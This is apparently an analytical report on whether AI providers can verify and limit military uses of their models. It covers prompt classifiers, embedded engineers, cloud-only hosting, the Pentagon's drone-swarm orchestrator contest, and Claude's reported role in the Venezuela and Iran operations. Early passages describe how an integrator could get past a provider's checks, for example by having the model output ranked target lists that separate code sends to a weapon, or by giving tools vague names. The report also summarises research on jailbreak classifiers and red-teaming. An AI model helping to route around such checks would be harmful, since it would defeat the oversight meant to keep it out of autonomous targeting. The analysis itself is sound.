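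If the integrator connected the model to a tool called "engage" that fires at a given set of coordinates, OpenAI could refuse to let its model work with any such tool. It could also hold back the model's call to the tool until it received a message showing that an officer had approved the target. This would come close to technical human control, but the customer's software writes the approval message and could produce one automatically.

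The integrator can avoid the check by having the model return a ranked list, as in the original example, and having a separate program read the first line and call "engage". The weapon fires at the same vehicle, but the provider sees only a list. A tool with a vague name, such as "send message", could have a similar effect. OpenAI's service can therefore prevent its model from giving the final command to a weapon much more reliably than it can prevent the model from choosing the target.

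### Published error rates

OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its classifiers. The best comparison comes from research on the classifiers designed to stop jailbreaks of Anthropic's public chatbot. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help, such as help making a chemical weapon. A classifier of this kind can wrongly block a harmless exchange, called a false positive, or let a harmful one through.

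*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured how its classifiers affected ordinary users, using 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the free and paid versions of Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations. The researchers had adjusted the thresholds and broadened the training data to reduce false positives. In automated tests, the classifiers also defended against varied jailbreaks, including previously unseen kinds of attack.

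A 0.38 percent rate of extra refusals would rarely affect a single user, but it adds up in a large organisation. GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work, passed a million users within two months, according to *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026). It now offers a military version of ChatGPT cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, according to *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026). If each of a million users had one conversation in a day, the same rate would mean 3,800 extra refusals. Suppose that 100 of the million conversations crossed a red line and that the classifier caught 90 of them. If all the extra refusals were mistakes, only 90 of 3,890 blocked conversations, or about 2 percent, would be real violations. OpenAI would need people with clearances to separate the violations from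 the mistakes, and the department, facing 3,800 mistaken refusals a day, would have reason to ask for fewer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four systems in deployment and in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to get past a safeguard. The older design used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. The newer designs use an "exchange classifier", which reads the two together, so it is a direct example of *f*(*x*, *y*). The final version adds a first check that takes little compute. This check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally. The researchers counted how many serious weaknesses the testers found per thousand attempts, and measured refusals during the first week on public traffic. The final version was the most robust and needed the least compute, and the researchers considered its refusal rate acceptable.

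These results show that classifiers can get better at recognising dangerous text without refusing many ordinary requests. The results apply fairly well to military requests whose wording reveals the violation. An officer's attempt to trick the model into writing software for a weapon that his policy forbids would resemble the tests, though the classifier would need training on that subject.

The false-positive rate carries over less well because military traffic is different. Most people on a public chatbot rarely discuss weapons, so a mention of explosives helps a classifier identify barred requests. Military staff may discuss weapons all day for legitimate reasons. A classifier tuned on public conversations would probably block far more legitimate military conversations, and retuning it to allow them would also let more barred requests through. Outsiders can't measure either effect because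 they can't see the Pentagon's classified traffic.

The published rates don't apply at all to identical exchanges. The researchers could label a conversation as harmful or harmless by reading it, but in the vehicle example the label depends on what happened afterwards, which the conversation doesn't show. The linear probe has the same problem because it uses the model's internal numbers, which the model computes from the same text. Even a classifier that recognised every jailbreak could not identify the 30 lists that went to the firing system.

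### OpenAI's staff inside the department

Staff whom OpenAI sends to the department could learn things the transcripts don't show. In its post, OpenAI promises that engineers with clearances will help the government and that safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". According to The Intercept, under the February 27 amendment, the engineers will help government employees install and use the system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations.

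An engineer in such a place could see how the integrator has connected the model, which standing instructions it receives, and where its answers go. In the example, an engineer who helped link the program to the firing system would know what happened to those lists without reading any of the 1,000 exchanges. An engineer can also ask what a piece of software is for and notice when the answer makes no sense. A few engineers with access to the connected systems might well do more to support OpenAI's claim of independent verification than a better classifier would.

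In debates about weapons, "in the loop" usually means that a person has to approve an action before it happens. OpenAI's published post describes a much smaller role, saying that its researchers will "help improve systems over time". NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, a syndicated report that relies on one unnamed person, says Altman told employees on March 3 that the department would listen to their technical expertise but did not want their views on whether particular military actions were good ideas. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said. An OpenAI engineer in a command post could presumably explain that the model is unreliable at identifying vehicles but could not veto an attack on one.

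An engineer sent by OpenAI would not see every use of the model. OpenAI has not said how many people it will send or which systems they may inspect. Even people with clearances usually see only the classified information their jobs require, so an engineer who repairs the document search in one headquarters might never hear about a firing system in another. After he leaves, someone can change the program that calls the model so that it sends coordinates to a new weapon, without changing the requests to the model. If he discovers a barred use, secrecy rules may prevent him from describing it to colleagues without clearances, who could include the managers deciding whether to end the contract. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the department broke the terms, but its managers would first have to learn of the violation.

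The engineers' position also affects their independence. They work for a company that wants to keep the contract, in an office that controls their access, and their task is to make the system useful. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, said a related part of the contracts, in which the companies forecast the risks of their own products, was a conflict of interest. She wanted independent assessment instead.

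Close cooperation can still produce useful information, because the people who build a connection understand it best. Verification would benefit more if OpenAI's safety researchers could inspect every connection between the model and other military software, before it goes into service and after each change, and could report violations to someone at OpenAI with the power to act. The "System Oversight" section may or may not give them those rights.

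## Cloud and edge: whether a remote model can direct an autonomous weapon

OpenAI also defended its agreement by arguing that nobody can build its models into a weapon if they stay in a data centre, an argument that does not depend on anyone screening prompts. "Autonomous systems require inference at the edge," its national security chief wrote on X, in a post quoted in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Inference means running a trained model. She concluded that if OpenAI offered its models only through a cloud API, an interface that lets a customer's programs send requests to a remote model, they could not be "integrated directly into weapons systems, sensors, or other operational hardware". OpenAI made the same argument when it announced the agreement.

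The reasoning is that a weapon in battle has to react at once and may lose its connection, so the model controlling it must be on board. Much depends on the word "directly", though. If a model in a data centre picks a target and separate software on a drone carries out the attack, the model is not directly integrated into the weapon, but it still determines what the drone attacks.

### The compromise that Anthropic reportedly rejected

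Anthropic heard a similar proposal during its own talks with the Pentagon, according to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon could promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons. Claude might then combine intelligence reports before an operation, but it would not decide to kill.

Anthropic reportedly answered that the line between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can work through mesh networks, in which each machine relays messages for the others, and these networks can include a cloud data centre. Designers build the drones to survive without a connection to the data centre, but a military will want to keep as much of that connection as possible because it gives the drones access to more powerful models.

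This account comes from a single unnamed source familiar with the negotiations. Transformer and Hvylya's *A gradient, not a wall* repeat it, but both credit The Atlantic, so they don't confirm it. Engadget quoted a remark that described OpenAI's deal as the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". This is consistent with the account, but the remark may refer to the whole deal rather than cloud hosting. The Atlantic's source also said that the talks failed over the analysis of bulk data about Americans, so Anthropic may have objected to the cloud proposal without treating it as decisive.

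Hayden Field of The Verge, whom Transformer quotes, reported a similar objection to OpenAI's deal. She wrote that even if a local machine makes most decisions to kill, most of the decisions leading up to them involve running powerful algorithms in the cloud. Her source was also unnamed and may have been the same person. The dispute is largely about engineering, which readers can assess without knowing who the sources were.

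### How much delay each task allows

Suppose a group of drones is attacking the rocket battery from the earlier example. To stay in the air, each drone has to correct its motors perhaps 100 times a second. To track its target, it has to update the vehicle's position about once a second. Something also has to decide which drone goes to which vehicle, and that plan might change every three minutes.

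A remote model can help with a task only if its answer arrives before the situation has changed too much. In a hypothetical but plausible case, the request takes 0.3 seconds to reach the data centre, the provider's software takes 0.1 seconds to screen it, and the model takes 1.2 seconds to compute an answer. Screening the answer takes another 0.1 seconds and sending it back takes 0.3, for a total of two seconds.

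| Task | Time between decisions | What happens in two seconds | Could the remote model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | 0.01 seconds | The drone needs 200 corrections | No |
| Target tracking | 1 second | A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels 30 metres | Not well enough for a strike |
| Target assignment | 3 minutes | About 1 percent of the interval passes | Yes |

For a moving target, the longest workable delay is roughly the position error the task allows divided by the target's speed. If a drone must come within 1.5 metres of a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second, its information can be at most 0.1 seconds old. Deciding which drone to send might require knowing the vehicle's position only to within 600 metres, which permits a delay of up to 40 seconds.

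Faster computers would help with tracking but would do little for flight control. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 0.01 seconds, so a data centre more than 1,500 kilometres away could not return a correction in time, even if the model computed it instantly.

Engineers have little reason to run tasks that need a fast response remotely. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that a drone can classify the objects in its camera feed and adjust its flight path without waiting for the cloud. The largest models, however, don't fit on many devices. *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that chips for onboard use do orders of magnitude fewer calculations than the processors the best models need, which are too big and use too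 much power to go onboard. OpenAI therefore gave up little when it promised to keep its most capable models off edge devices, since they would not have run on a cheap drone.

These calculations support OpenAI's position on flight control and the last seconds of an attack, but they support Anthropic's on the choice of target. An autonomous weapon selects its targets as well as attacking them, and the selection can happen during the slow task, when a remote model has enough time to respond. If a cloud model assigns drone 3 to vehicle 7, and the drone flies there and strikes without anyone's approval, the system as a whole has selected and engaged a target, and the cloud model made the selection.

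CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* distinguishes autonomy on the drone from autonomy in the "orchestration" software that combines sensor feeds and assigns tasks to many drones. It argues that the Pentagon should count orchestration software as a weapon system in its own right when it can select and engage targets. If the Pentagon accepted that definition, an autonomous weapon could run entirely in a data centre.

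### What happens when the link fails

Most current drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, the drones fall or drift off course, according to CSIS. The same conditions would also cut a drone off from a cloud model.

Depending on its onboard software, the drone might then land, turn back, circle or continue with its last instruction. If it continues, it keeps any target the cloud model chose before the failure. The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from the American company Neros, whose winning design can "fly itself to an operator-selected target" when communications fail, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026). A person picks the target in that design, but this kind of terminal guidance needs only a target to fly to, so it would work the same way if a cloud model supplied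 one.

Jamming therefore limits a cloud model to choices it makes while the link works. Jamming can also prevent an officer from cancelling those choices. If vehicle 7 stops beside an ambulance after the link fails, only the drone's onboard software could still abort the attack.

CSIS says that no one has yet fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission by itself, from planning a route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Elsewhere in the same paper, CSIS says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous" systems in Ukraine, so it seems to use the term in two senses. Narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition, are routine in Ukraine. As long as most drones combine some onboard autonomy with an external link, "gradient" is a fair description. OpenAI's argument better fits a future drone that does everything alone.

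### Outputs that keep working without the model

A cloud model can also contribute to a weapon that never connects to it. Suppose that in March an engineer asks the model to label 50,000 photographs of vehicles as trucks, launchers or ambulances. She uses the labels to train a small recognition model, which she loads onto a drone in June. The small model learned to recognise launchers from the large model's answers and runs on the drone itself, so the drone would work just as well if the provider had closed her account in April.

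The engineer could also ask the cloud model to write part of the drone's software, or an officer could load a target list before launch. These are all ordinary ways around the cloud. CSIS explains in its work on edge AI that training happens in central data centres because it needs so much data and computing power, even if the finished model later runs on a small device.

These outputs remain useful for different lengths of time. A list of moving vehicles may be out of date in five minutes, while a list of bridges could last for years. Labelled photographs stay useful until the enemy changes its equipment or camouflage, and software lasts as long as someone maintains it. Cloud hosting gives a provider more influence over attacks on moving targets than on fixed ones, because the customer has to keep requesting new outputs.

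It also keeps the large model's general abilities off the drone, which gets only a fixed part of the large model's knowledge. The small recognition model may distinguish a launcher from a truck, but it can't assess a new intelligence report or recognize that a column of launchers is part of a parade.

The provider's best chance to object is when it receives the request, but a military request to label trucks would look much like one from a traffic agency. OpenAI's contract may not help much either. It provides that the "AI System" will not independently direct certain autonomous weapons, and the department could argue that a program the system wrote earlier is not part of the system. OpenAI's red line against using its "technology" to direct such weapons is broader and might cover the program, but OpenAI would have to know the program existed to enforce it.

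### The Pentagon's drone-swarm challenge

In January 2026, several AI companies had to decide how closely they would let their models be involved with weapons. On January 13, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a group of drones, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, ran the challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. One reason to want such software is that drones require many people. CSIS counts three to six for a single small attack drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander.

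Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the warfare group's director, called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. Another official said the software would "directly impact the lethality" of the department's drones. The plan has five phases, starting with software alone and later involving real vehicles, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026). Later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and eventually "launch to termination".

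Under the guidance for entrants, the orchestrator must cope with intermittent connections and may eventually have to run "in a disconnected, edge environment without access to the cloud", as reported in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). It must also show operators accurately whether they still have contact, so that they don't think they have control after losing it. A company that could offer only a hosted model might do well in the early phases and then be unable to meet a later requirement to run without the cloud.

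Swarms must also stay within limits that the operator sets, according to NextGenDefense. One sample order in the guidance is for the vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". An officer could give that order at noon, before anyone knows about a truck that drives over the line at three o'clock. Some program then has to decide whether the truck is a threat, and perhaps what to do about it.

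OpenAI appeared as a partner in two of the bids the Pentagon selected. One came from a team led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition, with Sierra Nevada Corporation handling integration and the start-up Noda AI supplying the software that controls the drones. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites two people who said OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets. A diagram in the bid places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines, so the model would act after the officer's command and before the drone-control software.

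Whether translation involves choosing targets depends on the command. If an officer says "send drone 3 to attack vehicle 7", the model only has to reformat the command. If he says "attack the launchers at the junction", some program has to work out which of the twelve vehicles are launchers, and if the language model does that, it selects the targets. Several defence officials wanted to restrict generative AI to translating commands and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. That restriction would limit the model much more if officers also had to name each target.

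Anthropic proposed a larger role for Claude. A person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg, whose report ThePrint carried, that Claude would translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet but would not do autonomous targeting or make decisions about weapons. The person said Anthropic believed the work did not cross its red line, because a human could still monitor the system and stop it. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not establish why.

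Anthropic offered to coordinate drone swarms while it was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. If the reports are right, these positions were fairly consistent, because the company cared whether a person had control, not where the model ran. That would also explain why a promise about the cloud did not satisfy it. Its position is weaker on the human's ability to stop the system. A person watching forty drones may have only a few seconds to notice that one has chosen the wrong vehicle, and a weapon that attacks unless someone intervenes is still selecting its own targets.

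SpaceX and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, also submitted a successful bid, and The Decoder describes them as working on the whole project, while OpenAI has a narrow part. Google's bid succeeded too, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that, after an internal ethics review, the company told the government on February 11 that it was leaving. By leaving, Google avoided the problem of controlling its model after delivery, but had no say in how the other entrants built the system.

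Most of what the public knows about these bids comes from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed people and some documents. The bids describe plans, which testing may have changed. The challenge was supposed to last six months, but on November 19 the department said only that the programme had advanced and that it would publish results when the competition ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators ran live tests and considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could work with different vehicles. Reducing workload is sensible, but one way to do it is to ask the operator for fewer decisions.

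A related Pentagon experiment shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell what a human decided. On January 8, one drone led three others in an attack on three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both statements could be true if the operator marked the tanks beforehand and the drone then recognised them, but the video alone suggests a more autonomous system than the one Auterion described.

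### Models that anyone can download

The OpenAI model in the two successful bids was an open-weight model that the company had already released for anyone to download, not one of its most advanced. Developers can retrain such a model to refuse less. They can also run it on their own hardware, including a computer at the edge, which makes it a natural choice for a contest whose software may have to work without the cloud.

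The Los Angeles Times published its report on February 17, eleven days before OpenAI announced that its agreement with the Pentagon was cloud-only. The report and the announcement are consistent because the agreement covers only the models OpenAI supplies under it. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its partners had chosen the open model themselves, and that if the Pentagon picked one of those partners, OpenAI would ensure that any use was consistent with its policies. OpenAI could press a partner to comply, especially if the partner wanted help with installation or future business. But it has no technical way to see what a downloaded copy does or to switch it off.

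The bids show that contractors are willing to use an open model for military command software, but not that one has run on a drone in combat. The weapons now in use rely on other software, and nothing in the published descriptions of the Neros drones, or of the Bumblebee drones in Ukraine, suggests that they carry a large language model.

If a provider refuses edge deployment, a contractor that wants a language model on a device can therefore use an open one. The refusal still puts the contractor at a disadvantage, because the open model may be less capable and need more work. That disadvantage is probably small for a narrow task such as turning "form a line to the left" into instructions for five boats. It would be larger for a task that needs the judgement of the best hosted models, which are also the hardest to fit on a drone.

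### Which autonomous weapons the cloud limit excludes

Cloud-only hosting rules out a drone that carries the provider's best model and uses it to find, choose and attack targets while out of contact. It also rules out any weapon that needs the hosted model to steer it through the last seconds of an attack. Some of this protection depends on who holds the model file. If the government or its cloud contractor has a copy, the contract and the model's size keep it off other machines, and the provider may not find out if someone moves it.

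The limit is much weaker for a weapon at a fixed site. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave Pirate Wires (2026) two examples of defences that need automation: a laser that protects a sleeping base from hundreds of drones, and a shield that has 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile. A base can have a cable to a data centre, which radio jamming can't disrupt. A two-second delay would take up only about 2 percent of the shield's 90 seconds, so a remote model would have time to help choose an interceptor, although the interceptor would have to guide itself. Michael's examples undermine the claim that every autonomous weapon needs its AI at the edge, though they don't establish that a language model would be good at this work.

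Other autonomous weapons work without a language model, so AI companies' hosting terms don't affect them. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles near a ship. It dates from the 1980s and can operate fully autonomously, as Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) points out.

The cloud limit also doesn't cover a networked swarm that gets its targets from a hosted model and attacks them with its own onboard software. OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers and its staff inside the department to enforce its red line in that case.

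## Claude in the Venezuela and Iran operations: from model output to military action

The Pentagon's drone-swarm contest involves weapons still in development. Journalists have linked Claude to two military operations: the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, and the US air campaign against Iran that began on February 28. In both, the model reportedly ran in software for planners and commanders rather than in a weapon. Officials have said little on the record about Claude's part in either operation, so it matters who made each claim.

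### The Maduro raid

US special operations forces raided Venezuela on January 3 and captured Maduro, as Scientific American recounts. No Americans died, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), but Cuba and Venezuela both said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died.

Unnamed people first made the claim that the military used Claude in the Venezuela raid, telling the Wall Street Journal in a report published on February 13 that the model had reached the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters relayed the claim the same day in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026), but could not immediately verify it. Two unnamed sources, who may have been among the same people, told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid as well as in the preparations.

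Claude's role is much less clear. Axios could not confirm it, though the military had earlier used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, wrote that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the capture, which would probably place it in a headquarters. In his opinion, Claude "played no meaningful role" because the technology wasn't good enough yet. People at Palantir told him that language models usually make up 10 to 20 percent of one of its customised applications and are often there to make the program easier to use.

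That percentage describes Palantir's products in general, not the software that ran on January 3. It is also a poor measure of influence, because the component that writes a two-sentence summary for a commander may be a small part of the program but produce the only text he reads.

The Pentagon has come close to confirming that Claude was used in the Venezuela raid, but hasn't described how. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment' when defense leaders realized* (Ma, 2026) quotes Emil Michael's remarks on a March 6 podcast, where he recalled asking himself what would have happened if the software had failed or refused a request in "the next fight like this one". This implies that it had worked in the raid. In a March 2 memorandum, Michael had complained that Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" during active operations. The passage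 that the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted from the memorandum doesn't name the operation, but it matches what he said about Venezuela on the podcast. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to say whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation.

### What Anthropic asked Palantir

Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it could learn of the use only from someone else. According to Albergotti, the subject came up soon after the raid, at a regular check-in between Palantir and Anthropic. An Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive, who gathered that Anthropic disapproved. The executive then reported the conversation to the Pentagon, according to an unnamed senior defence official.

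The published accounts don't explain why Anthropic raised the subject. If the conversation took place soon after January 3, it came weeks before the Journal's report. Anthropic may have guessed that Claude had been used, because it was then the only model of its kind on the military's classified systems. The accounts also describe how the question sounded to Palantir but don't give Palantir's answer, so Anthropic may have learned nothing.

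The Pentagon's version comes from named and unnamed officials. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, an unnamed senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had used Claude. The official said the question implied possible disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". Michael told a similar story on the podcast. In his sworn declaration of March 17, he referred to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor.

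Anthropic called Albergotti's account "false". Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the department, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Because the denial excludes routine technical discussions, the two sides may be describing the same conversation and disagreeing about its tone. A question at a regular check-in could seem routine and technical to the person asking it, but alarming to a Palantir executive concerned mainly about the Pentagon's reaction.

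In the California lawsuit, Judge Lin found that the government's record doesn't show whether the Anthropic executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the work, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop Claude's use, and nobody disputed Amodei's assurance that the company had no objection. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, might be able to say more, but in an interview for *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026), he declined to give details of his discussions with the two sides.

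"It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp said in that interview. If so, Palantir is much better placed than Anthropic to know which military programs send requests to Claude. But it is a poor source for Anthropic, because the Pentagon is one of its main customers. Karp said he thinks the department should have "wide license" to use these products, and Albergotti writes that Palantir declines on principle to control how the US government uses its technology. When Anthropic raised its question with the Palantir executive, the executive informed the Pentagon.

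Michael told Hegseth about the question, and he says it made the Pentagon's leaders realise how much they depended on a single AI supplier. Michael then contacted OpenAI, and the department also brought in xAI. An unnamed official told Axios that the department had to reconsider its partnership with any company that might jeopardise an operation. Another provider could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to ask. A provider could instead negotiate a requirement that the integrator report certain uses, but the customer would have to accept it, and only people with the right clearances could receive a report on a classified operation.

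### How Maven gets from sensor data to a strike

According to the reports, Claude was part of the Maven Smart System in the Iran campaign. Palantir built this targeting and command program for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the program in detail, using public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. CSIS estimates that the program now has roughly 80,000 users.

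Maven first combines information on one map. The information may include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents, in formats that older military systems could not easily exchange. In 2024, the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which oversees US military operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

Image-recognition models then search the video and satellite pictures for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. Analysts can check and correct the labels. When a user selects a target, another algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, and that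 people moved detections between them by hand.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes, with the help of Shashank Joshi of The Economist, the longer planning process that Maven fits into. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff compile a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. Specialists match weapons to the targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write orders for the units that will carry it out. Maven can shorten several of these stages, but it doesn't replace all the people in them.

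Accounts of the Iran war describe a larger role for the software. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* reproduces a passage in which the Post attributes its account of Maven's "real-time targeting and target prioritization" to three unnamed people familiar with the system. The Guardian reported that Palantir's system also recommends weapons, based on stocks and past results against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises both reports. These claims concern the whole system, so they don't show which functions relied on Claude.

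### Where Claude fits in

Maven connects to language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which offers Claude on classified networks. Karp confirmed in March 2026 that Palantir's products were "integrated with Anthropic", and CSIS writes that Claude has so far powered Maven's language-model functions. It is therefore well established that Maven includes Claude, but the claim that planners used Claude for the strikes on Iran comes mainly from unnamed sources. Responsible Statecraft reports that some of them told Bloomberg that Claude was central to Maven.

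Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, has confirmed only that his forces used AI. In a video on March 11, he credited "advanced AI tools" with sifting large amounts of data in seconds. He named no product in the remarks DefenseScoop quoted.

Sean Batir is one of the few named sources on the individual steps. Until he left government in 2025, he was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. He described what language models can do in an interview for Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS draws on.

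| Step | What Claude or another language model could do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bring information together | Answer questions in ordinary language about documents that users upload | Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed |
| Detect objects | Nothing described; image-recognition models do this | CSIS |
| Interpret detections | Find patterns in thousands of detections over time and help to work out what the enemy intends | Batir, by name |
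| Rank targets | Disputed; Maven reportedly ranked targets in Iran, but Joshi says Claude does not directly recommend them | Unnamed sources for Maven's ranking; Joshi, by name, on Claude |
| Choose a weapon | Help to develop possible courses of action, while a separate algorithm ranks the weapons | Batir, by name; CSIS |
| Order the strike | Nothing described; a user gives the order | Pentagon demonstrations |

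Defense One describes Claude as an add-on to Maven and notes that the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model. Following Joshi, it calls Claude a sophisticated interface that helps the other modules work together. This is compatible with what Bloomberg's sources said, since an interface can be central to how people use a program without calculating the rankings itself.

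Whether Claude acts as an interface or makes a recommendation depends partly on what the user types, though. If an officer asks it to show every launcher within 50 kilometres of a port, Claude can fetch the list from another module. If the officer asks which launchers matter most tonight, any useful answer is a recommendation. The officer may ask both questions within a minute, using the same software.

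Estimates of the effect on speed are also hard to check. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. CSIS repeats the figures without giving the measurements behind them. The evidence for Maven as a whole is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people.

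### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, which calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* attributes a first-day figure of 1,000 to CENTCOM. Adm. Brad Cooper said US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by March 11. His later *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026) reports more than 13,500 strikes and more than 10,200 flights in 38 days of major combat. One target may take several strikes, so the strike total is not directly comparable with the target counts.

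On average, US forces hit a target about every 86 seconds on the first day and about every three minutes up to March 11. Over the 38 days, they carried out a strike roughly every four minutes. These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many teams work at once and staff can approve targets long before the aircraft take off. They don't measure Claude's contribution either, because the first day's total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready and how many targets planners had listed before the war.

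In the March 11 video that DefenseScoop quoted, Cooper said that people would always make the final decision on whether and when to fire at a target. According to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, he repeated at a Pentagon briefing on April 16 that "Humans are always in the loop in this process". These official statements describe how the command works. They don't cover what the people deciding saw on their screens or whether anyone can review targets effectively at this pace.

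### Whether either use broke Anthropic's policy

The department's platform partners had agreed to a shorter list of restrictions than Anthropic's general usage policy. That list permitted foreign intelligence analysis and barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Readers of the early news reports could easily have thought the general policy applied. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* quoted the general policy, which bars customers from using Claude to facilitate violence and mentions "battlefield management applications" among its restrictions. Maven would be hard to reconcile with those terms.

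Under the shorter list, the Maduro raid was almost certainly allowed. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the contract "clearly permitted" the use Anthropic questioned, and a source familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its policy in every case. Both had reasons to say this, since Michael wanted to portray the question as unreasonable and Anthropic wanted to keep its customer. Still, no account of the raid describes an autonomous weapon or surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's confidence must have rested largely on what its partners and the department told it.

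Whether Claude's use in Iran complied with the policy depends on what the people approving targets did. If Claude summarised intelligence and officers chose the targets, the use probably complied, even though it led to thousands of strikes. Cooper told Congress that the campaign included the first US combat use of a class of one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets. The published accounts don't connect Claude to those drones, though they are an obvious place to look for autonomous targeting. The accounts also don't describe Maven sending a target to any weapon without a person's approval.

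A model can have a large effect on an attack even when a person approves every strike. Suppose image-recognition software has marked 600 vehicles in a region, and an officer asks Claude for the 40 most likely to be missile launchers. Claude reads the reports and returns 40, with a one-sentence explanation for each. The officer spends five minutes on each of the 40, rejects 6 and approves 34. He has made every decision to strike, and by most readings of the policy, the system has not acted autonomously.

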